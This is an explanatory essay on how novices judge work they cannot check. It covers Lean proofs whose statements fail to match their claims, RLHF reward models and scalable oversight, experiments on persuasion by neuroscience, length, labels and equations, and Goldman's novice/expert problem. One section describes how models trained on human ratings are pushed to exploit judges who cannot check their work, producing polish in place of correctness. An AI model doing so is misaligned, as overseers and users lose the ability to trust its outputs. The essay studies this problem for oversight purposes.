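# How non-experts judge convincing work, and how scalable oversight tries to help them

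## What is the problem with judging work you cannot check?

People often have to accept or reject work in fields they do not know. A patient may have to act on a diagnosis, or a manager on delivered software, without being able to check the reasoning behind it. Here, a novice is someone who lacks the knowledge needed to check a claim in its field. Novices tend to judge work by its fluency, length, jargon and confidence. This has become a technical problem in artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers, and the models now produce work that few people, sometimes nobody, can check. Researchers call methods meant to keep supervision reliable under those conditions *scalable oversight*.

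Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925) described this problem long before machine learning existed. In it, Socrates questions Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric who holds that an orator can be more convincing than a doctor, even about health. Socrates gets him to admit that this is true only in front of a crowd, meaning people ignorant of medicine, because the orator would not be more convincing among those who know. So a speaker without knowledge is more convincing than a speaker with it, provided the audience has none either, and all the ignorant speaker needs is "some device of persuasion". Gorgias replies by asking whether it isn't a great convenience to match the professionals by learning one art and skipping the others.

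In Book X of Plato's *Republic* (Shorey's translation, 1930), the deceiver is a painter who knows nothing of carpentry. He paints a carpenter and shows the picture from a distance, and children and simple people think they see a real one. The deception depends largely on distance, so anyone fooled could discover it by walking up and touching the picture. The orator's crowd has no similarly easy way to check what he says about medicine. Plato also offers two remedies. One is measuring, counting and weighing, which correct the eye when a thing looks bigger or more bent than it is. The other is to ask the person who uses the thing. The flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker does better to believe him.

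### Three grounds for accepting an answer

Plato's remedies match two of the reasons people accept answers. People can check an answer by following the reasoning, redoing the calculation or trying it out. They can also trust its source, because the doctor has a license or the adviser has been right before. If they can do neither, they can go by how the answer looks.

Most of what anyone knows rests on trust, so there is nothing shameful in relying on it, but people still have to decide whom to trust, which philosophers treat as a separate problem. The way work looks is also some evidence of its quality, and a muddled letter from a lawyer is a fair reason to worry. But looks can mislead, because whoever produces the work can improve them without improving the substance, usually with less effort.

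People can easily mistake trusting a result for checking it. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, many of them with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know a conclusion until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. Friedman trusts the computer that did the checking, and someone who reads in the news that Lean accepted a proof trusts the reporter as well.

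### When checking is easier than producing

How hard it is for a novice to judge work depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the task. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives examples across the range. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check for repeated digits in each row, column and box, and the check works regardless of who filled in the grid or whether they are honest. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

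Wei also points out that preparation can make a hard check easy. Anyone can mark a competition problem with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can accept or reject a solution without reading it. In both cases, someone who knew more did the difficult part in advance. Wei also thinks any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works, even though it takes a team of engineers years to build. That seems too generous, because a layperson can check that the photos load but can't tell from using the site whether it leaks passwords.

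A medical opinion is hard to check, which makes it closer to the password question than to the sudoku. The patient can wait to see what happens, but the outcome is weak evidence about the advice because many complaints clear up on their own and some treatments do harm slowly. A second doctor can check the advice, but that costs about as much as the first consultation. Research plans are even harder to check, because their value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet, and a good plan can fail where a poor one succeeds by luck. In both cases, readers can quickly see whether the text is well organized and mentions the expected considerations, and they may mistake that for checking the advice.

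How hard work is to check also depends on its author's motives. An author who wants scrutiny can write in short steps and use standard methods, but one who only wants approval can choose whatever form best hides mistakes. The reader then faces the hardest cases by the author's design rather than by chance.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reader

Mathematics comes closest to the sudoku because of proof assistants such as Lean. A mathematician or an AI model writes the statement of a theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in very small steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Someone who can't follow any of the argument can therefore still learn that it is valid. But the kernel checks only the proof, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches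 what the author meant.

The slip can be tiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c range over Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The equation holds when all three are zero, so the formal statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

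That slip does little harm because nobody can prove the resulting statement. A slip that produces a true but trivial statement is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for instance, an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. A faithful version needs one point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the order is reversed, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Lean would certify a proof of the reversed statement, and a reader who trusted its label would learn nothing about maxima.

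An expert who knows Lean will usually catch such things in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. In OpenAI's October release, the problem was often simpler. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean code for the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, covers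 only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a theorem came with Lean code would have been wrong about one time in eight.

Even when a certificate proves the right statement, the written proof beside it can be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. Their proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1. They asked a ChatGPT model to turn this argument into Lean. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof, which certified the theorem but left the error in the written proof. They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time.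 For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the closest Lean version. They accept the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is mistaken, but they argue that it still needs ordinary review.

Even when a check exists, people may be unable to run it. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, and could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nearly everyone else who believes that the code compiles is relying on someone else's word.

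### When experts struggle too

Specialists can end up in something like a novice's position within their own specialty. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the citations often irrelevant and confusing, had an AI model piece together basic claims scattered across the paper, and thought nobody could read it without such help. The theorem was true and the proof had a Lean certificate, so the paper's dreadful appearance was, unusually, misleading.

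STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because of a related worry. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee writes that AI tools have made it much easier for people to produce papers that advance or solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. These people could probably not explain their result or answer questions about it. The committee was also concerned about volume. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess for 2027. STOC's public list had 1,665.

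The new rules limit each author to five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public, partly so that reviewers can run them through AI models without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, production quality does not count, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

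The video tests the source. This is reasonable, since it is harder to hide a poor understanding of a proof when explaining it aloud than when handing over a PDF. But the video is weak evidence about the theorem, because an author who thoroughly understands a subtly wrong proof will give a good talk, and an author with a correct proof from an AI model may give a bad one. The committee calls the whole package an experiment.

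Hiring committees face a similar problem when they judge candidates. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) lists what computer science departments already use instead of reading candidates' work, such as paper counts and recommendation letters. AI inflates the paper counts and increasingly seems to write the letters. He expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once departments start judging by them. He recommends a statement from a group of theory faculty, under which committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onward and test much harder whether the candidate understands them.

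### From a rater's opinion to a training signal

AI developers face the same choice about what to base a judgment on, but on a far larger scale. Three terms help describe it. The *judge* is the person or AI model that decides whether an output is correct, or which of two outputs is better. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which experimenters know and use to score the judge. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the judge accepts as correct.

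When a model's output is easy to check, developers can run tests or consult an answer key and reward the model when its output passes, without relying on anyone's opinion. Wei's "verifier's law" is the generalization that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Advice, essays and plans have no answer key, so somebody has to judge which answer is better.

The standard way to use such opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks one. Training generates far more answers than people could rate, so developers use the raters' choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings. It assigns each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer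 B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. Then the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Information about which answers are correct enters this process only through the raters. If they pick a wrong answer because it reads better, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores, including among the thousands of answers that no person will see.

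Trained models have the same incentive as the imitator Plato describes, who does not know whether his work is good and so makes whatever "appears beautiful to the ignorant multitude". How far models come to exploit judges who cannot check their work is an empirical question.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to judge such work better, though the meaning of the term has shifted. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. Hiring more raters would ease that problem, because it is a shortage of time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task". More raters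 do not help with that problem if none of them can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives the shortest definition, which also covers AI judges, as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the task with a group of people who have no medical training and must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also plenty of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The group might accept only the answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed to work. A model that has picked up a common error can repeat it consistently and give reasons for it.

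Many proposals try to give non-experts an easier check. A security hole in a long program is hard to find but often easy to confirm once someone points to the line, so an AI system might point it out to a judge who would never have found it alone. *Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, reports progress on such methods in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using them in production.

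## Why does appearance persuade people who lack expertise?

A patient who can't test a diagnosis can still notice that the doctor's letter is long, reads smoothly and uses clinical terms, and that the doctor sounds sure. These cues usually go with quality, because people who understand a subject can produce them more easily than people who don't.

How much a cue is worth depends on how much more often it comes with good work than with bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all answers to some question are right, and that 80% of the right answers are polished but only 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 are then polished and right and 10 are polished and wrong, so a reader who accepts every polished answer and nothing else will be right four times in five. The general rule is:

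odds that a polished answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that are polished ÷ share of wrong answers that are polished)

In the example, the odds that a polished answer is right are 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2), or four to one. Suppose a new tool lets anyone polish an answer without effort, so that 80% of the wrong answers are polished too. The odds fall to one to one, and polish no longer helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. In every 100 answers, a reader who still accepts the polished ones now accepts 40 wrong answers instead of 10. If people with weak answers polish harder than people with strong ones, the odds drop below one to one, and the reader would do better to distrust polished answers.

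Judging work by its appearance was sensible when readers formed the habit, and nothing in a text shows them that appearance has become a less reliable sign of quality. Readers therefore have trouble noticing the mistake. Psychologists study it by giving a text a cue that suggests quality, without improving its content, then seeing whether people rate it higher.

### Brain talk in psychology

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, which date from 2008. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation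 was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. A second version of each explanation added that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This addition names a place in the brain but doesn't explain why the error happens there.

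The experimenters tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, which had an average rating of 0.88, compared with −0.28 for the circular ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

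In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) write that the students were even more attracted to the added neuroscience than the novices were, which is surprising because the students knew more. They suggest that people who are currently learning how the brain works may give more weight to any mention of it. The comparison is shaky because it included only 22 students, but it fits a later experiment of theirs, described below, in which participants had to choose between explanations.

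The effect has held up since, though it is small and inconsistent for such a well-known finding. In a classroom version run from 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each read one explanation of the curse of knowledge and rated it from −2 to +2. Adding an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed the circular explanation's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied a great deal between yearly cohorts, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason for caution about any group of 22.

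These students may have been unusually hard to impress, but the explanation they read may also have been unusual. Väth and colleagues then studied 430 people online, who rated explanations of 18 different findings. The explanation of the curse of knowledge produced much the same pattern as it had in the classroom. Across all 18 findings, though, the neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the increase shrank as expertise grew. In the researchers' fitted model, the increase reaches zero somewhere between a degree in the natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople.

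### Why brain pictures did less

Brain images were once thought to be even more persuasive than text about the brain. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reported that people rated the scientific reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a brain image than when they included a bar graph or no image. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* describes the ten experiments they ran next. In these, 1,971 people read a news story about using brain scans to detect criminals, with or without a picture of frontal lobe activity, and rated on a four-point scale whether they agreed that brain imaging could serve as a lie detector. The picture had raised agreement by 0.26 points in the original experiment. Pooling the original and new data gave an estimate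 of 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

One possible explanation was that the public had grown wary of neuroscience in the meantime. To test this, the same team repeated the 2008 experiment on written neuroscience five times, using only circular explanations. In the pooled results of the five repeats and the original, irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. So people were still persuaded by neuroscience in writing, even though brain images had no such effect. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern within a single experiment, in which superfluous neuroscience text raised students' ratings and adding brain scans didn't raise them further. Farah and Hook's review, *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2013), also found little evidence that brain images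 are especially persuasive. It adds that a scan can be informative, in which case people would be right to find it persuasive.

Michael and colleagues offer two reasons why a picture might persuade so little. The news story already contained neuroscience, so the text may have persuaded readers before they looked at the image. And to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, a picture of them may be no more helpful than an ink blot. Pictures that do help people understand, such as a diagram of a bicycle pump, make related ideas come to mind more easily, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth, which is also the usual explanation for why fluent writing persuades.

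The second reason suggests that any cue can persuade novices only if they can read it as a sign of something. Anyone can recognize the grammar of an explanation in "Brain scans indicate that this happens because of", but a colored patch on a scan has no such grammar.

### Length, labels and equations

In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so people might simply have preferred longer explanations. Weisberg and colleagues separated the two effects in 2015 by padding the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimming the neuroscience ones. They asked undergraduates and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the results. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Quality had a much larger effect, with good explanations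 averaging 0.58 and circular ones, which only restated what they were meant to explain, averaging −0.13. But length and neuroscience contributed independently, so an author could use both to raise ratings by about 0.45 points, compared with 0.71 for replacing a restatement with an actual reason.

A simple mention of the brain was enough to produce the effect, and difficult words mattered little. In another experiment in the same paper, one group read about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe" while another read about "brain scans" and a "visual area", and their ratings did not differ.

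The paper also includes a test that resembles the comparisons developers use to train AI models. People saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that the two were equal. They picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation contained neuroscience and 72.0% when both did, but the figure fell to 51.7% when only the circular one did. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. One participant explained that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". When participants mentioned the brain in their written reasons, they counted it in the explanation's favor 84% of the time.

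Some of this attraction has a sensible basis. Scientists often explain a thing by its parts, as when chemists explain a molecule's behavior by its atoms. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which methods would help answer questions from five sciences. The participants mostly chose methods from the science in question or from the next more basic one, such as chemistry for biology, and the researchers considered these choices fairly well calibrated. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which irrelevant language from a more basic science raised people's ratings of explanations across fields, most strongly when neuroscience language was added to psychology. People seem to have learned correctly that good explanations often draw on a more basic science, and an author can exploit that by mentioning such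 a science without using it to explain anything.

A name can also make an explanation more convincing. In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested the effect of names in *The explanatory effect of a label*. Their participants read about Randy, who takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker suggests it as a joke. Some read that Randy has a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers had invented the word and attached it to four different sets of symptoms, but people found the explanation more satisfying when it included the name.

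A further experiment by Giffin and colleagues supports the idea that this happens partly because people infer from a name that some underlying cause produces the behavior. That inference is reasonable outside the laboratory, because doctors usually have some reason to think symptoms belong together before they name a condition. But someone who invents a label can prompt the same inference without having discovered a cause.

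Mathematics can impress people who cannot follow it. Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the effect of a criminal record on job applications. Eriksson picked one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation had no meaning in either context.

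| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the gains in the last two rows are statistically significant, and 16 people are too few to support a conclusion about medicine. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson presumes, but did not test, that people without mathematical training could not evaluate the equation. People with science degrees may also differ from the others in some other way.

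### When obscurity helps and when it doesn't

Both ease and obscurity persuade, although a meaningless equation should count against an abstract if people take ease as a sign of truth. Mathematicians do count it against the work, and Eriksson notes that reviewers in pure mathematics rarely tolerate a passage whose meaning is obscure. Readers in other fields may blame themselves for not understanding. Eriksson mentions the "guru effect", the anthropologist Dan Sperber's name for people's tendency to be impressed by what they don't understand.

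Clarity and obscurity can work together in one text. Each abstract in Eriksson's experiment was readable except for one sentence, so a reader could follow most of it and credit the rest to the researchers' skill. A text that is obscure throughout gives the reader less reason to trust it. Väth and colleagues cite research in which the public responded better to clear, simple information than to pompous language.

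Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they judge evidence. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a news article about an invented brain-scan study of violent offenders, some of whom had watched a video of an execution. Half the readers were told that the scans suggested the death penalty deters crime, and the other half were told that the scans did not suggest this. Supporters of the death penalty thought better of the neuroscience when the study found deterrence, while opponents thought better of it when the study found none. A second experiment, on abortion and whether a fetus feels pain, showed the same pattern.

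Every participant read some neuroscience, so the experiments can't show how much it added. They do show that novices can read critically when they dislike a conclusion. Participants questioned the study's quality, reproducibility and relevance when it contradicted their views, but accepted the same study when it supported them. Few people have strong feelings about the curse of knowledge or whether a piece of code is secure, so on most technical questions readers lack even this biased motive to look harder.

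### Good novices and careless experts

Novices did better in these experiments than the word "seductive" suggests. On average they preferred good explanations to circular ones, whether or not the explanations mentioned neuroscience. Even when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, people given three options picked the good explanation about half the time. One online worker dismissed the frontal lobes as "mumbo jumbo", and some undergraduates pointed out that saying where something happens does not explain why.

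But the task in these experiments was easy. A reader can notice that an explanation repeats the finding without knowing any neuroscience, because the finding is printed just above it. Wrong medical advice or a flawed proof rarely has such an obvious defect. To spot the error, a novice would need to know the right answer, or at least what a right answer has to account for. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well novices can judge wrong answers that seem to make sense.

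Väth and colleagues found no sign that the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations widened with expertise, and some experienced neuroscience researchers gave circular explanations two or three points out of a possible three. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts overestimate how well they understand their own field and so fill in what an explanation leaves out. But in a 2019 study that the team cites, experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap than the 0.89 and 0.20 in the online study, where most participants were not experts.

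Expertise seems to protect people most reliably against cues from their own field. Neuroscientists gave no extra credit for irrelevant neuroscience, and people trained in mathematics or science gave none for a meaningless equation. Eriksson's social scientists were experienced readers of research and would ordinarily count as experts on a sociology abstract, but they lacked the expertise to judge the equation in it. This matters for any work that crosses fields, because an author can place the weak step in whichever field the reader knows least.

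### Polished medical answers from AI

A language model can supply all these cues at once. It writes fluently and at whatever length the user wants, with technical terms and a confident tone, whether or not the answer is right. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024) asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors, and the rest were AI-generated answers of either high or low accuracy.

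| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.03 |

People rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on both measures. The inaccurate AI answers also averaged slightly higher than the doctors', but those differences were not statistically significant. This does not prove that people trusted the two equally, but if they had been able to spot the inaccurate advice, they should have rated it well below the doctors' answers.

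Accurate AI answers beat inaccurate ones by 0.20 points for trustworthiness, and inaccurate AI answers beat the doctors' by 0.21. So accuracy made about as much difference as whatever the AI answers had that the doctors' lacked. That quality can't be identified from the averages, but length is a plausible candidate, given the effect of padding on the psychology explanations. A fuller answer may serve a patient better, but a patient who doesn't know what a complete answer would contain can only judge how complete the answer looks.

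Part of the difference is probably that longer answers take doctors more time to write. A hurried doctor may send a short reply that is entirely correct, while a language model can add sentences almost instantly, whether its advice is good or bad. If a website carried both kinds of answer, a patient who judged them by their polish would mostly separate the AI's answers from the doctors' and would do little to separate right from wrong.

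## Can a novice tell which expert to trust?

A patient who can't judge a medical answer can try to judge the doctor who gave it. This is harder when two doctors disagree, because the patient has to decide which one knows more medicine without knowing any. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gave philosophers the standard version of this problem, in which two people who claim expertise contradict each other and a novice has no opinions about the field firm enough to choose between them. A scientist can test a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with what they already know, but a novice has nothing to compare them with.

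Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether novices can learn anything similar about a doctor or an economist. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Courts can't avoid the question either. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts that Judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how a jury could judge between two statements based on experience foreign to its own.

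### Judging the argument or the performance

Goldman sorts experts' statements by whether a novice can check them. *Esoteric* statements belong to the experts' field, and novices can't tell from their own knowledge whether they are true, either because they don't understand the words or because they understand the claim but can't test it. *Exoteric* statements are those a novice can check. For most patients, "this scan shows a tumor" is esoteric and "the hospital repeated the scan in March" is exoteric.

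Novices can't assess most of the premises in an expert's argument, or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. They therefore rarely get what Goldman calls *direct* justification, which requires good grounds to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. For *indirect* justification, the novice only has to watch how the experts argue. If one of them seems to know more, the novice has reason to think that this expert has good reasons and is more likely to be right, even without being able to assess those reasons.

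Goldman describes a debate in which one expert rebuts every piece of evidence his opponent offers, while she rebuts none of his. The novice can't tell whether any of the rebuttals is correct. Goldman still thinks this pattern, which he calls dialectical superiority, is a reasonable though inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He gives much less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert responds, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

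The legal scholar Scott Brewer argues in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* that judges and juries who don't understand science choose between experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanor, which is an arbitrary way to find the truth. Lawyers in adversarial courts can shop for a convincing witness, and Goldman reports Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is such a lucrative market for it.

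Performance can mislead even when nobody has paid for it. In *Experts*, a later chapter with the same main title as Goldman's paper, Thomas Grundmann describes a German dispute over nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. In 2018 the country's society of lung specialists concluded from some 400 papers that these gases harm old and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, replied that if this were true, regular smokers, who inhale vastly higher concentrations, would die within months. On a television talk show in January 2019, Köhler was quick-witted and incisive, while the epidemiologist who opposed him argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. Köhler seemed slightly more convincing. But he had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas his opponent studied their toxic effects and held the view of most scientists in the field.

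Köhler's argument probably worked because everyone already knew its main premise, that smokers don't die within months. But viewers had no way to check whether a healthy smoker's short, heavy doses are comparable to an ill person's constant small ones. Grundmann concludes that skill in argument has no substantial weight as a sign of expertise. One broadcast can't prove that, but viewers who judged by performance would probably have sided with Köhler, who had done no research on the subject.

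An unanswered objection is also hard to interpret, because an expert may have ignored it for being bad. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) replies to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who holds that experts must publicly answer even poor objections if laypeople are to be justified in trusting them. Levy points out that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't tell a good reply from an evasive one either. He thinks novices can often assume that experts would have dealt with a good objection by now. This is reasonable only if experts take up the objections that deserve it and change their minds when they should, and if the public hears about it when they do. Levy therefore limits this assumption to the broad outlines of matters that the public cares about.

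### When agreement adds nothing

If two experts disagree, the novice can ask what other experts think. Goldman urges caution about counting how many agree, using the example of a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers agreeing with him adds no evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed just as readily if he had been wrong.

The odds rule that applied to polished answers applies to experts too, with one ratio for each expert. When expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees:

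new odds = old odds × (chance that X makes the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y then agrees if it is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and expert X is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. X's word then raises the odds to 4 to 1. If expert Y is equally reliable and worked independently, Y's agreement raises them to 16 to 1. But if Y is a follower who always agrees with X, Y's agreement is equally likely whether X is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right.

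So the novice needs to know whether Y would have noticed if X had been wrong. Y might have run a separate experiment or checked X's reasons for flaws. Counting the experts who agree doesn't show this. Köhler had 113 co-signers, mostly doctors, but a viewer would have had to find out how many of them had looked into nitrogen oxides themselves. Goldman adds that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary ones, he would not tell a novice to believe the creationists, partly because he thinks they depend more on their opinion leaders.

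Grundmann trusts numbers more, provided that the people counted are scientists. He sees that this looks circular, since a novice must already know who the experts are to count them. He would therefore presume that working scientists have at least minimal expertise, because science normally selects for training, competition and criticism, and drop that presumption if there are signs that science no longer does so. Cheng's *The Consensus Rule* proposes something similar for courts. Jurors would decide whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. That question is easier, although the jurors would still have to identify the community.

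### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a university that awards a degree vouches for the holder's methods and basic knowledge. A novice who relies on a credential needs to know who issued it and whether the issuer knows the field.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, though it doesn't show which conclusions were wrong. The novice needs to know about both experts' interests, since either may be biased by them. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

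Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) later. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell that the room is cool again after a repair. Repeated successes are unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as there are when a doctor picks a medicine.

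Experts who pass such a test can also help a novice find others to trust, because they train other people and can judge their competence. But the novice has to be able to get an expert's track record and recognize a success. Jurors can't research a witness's past predictions, and Grundmann notes that many fields, including history and mathematics, make few predictions that a layperson could check.

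### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman picked the right signs of expertise and that people already use them. But he argues that using them well in persistent disputes takes expertise. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

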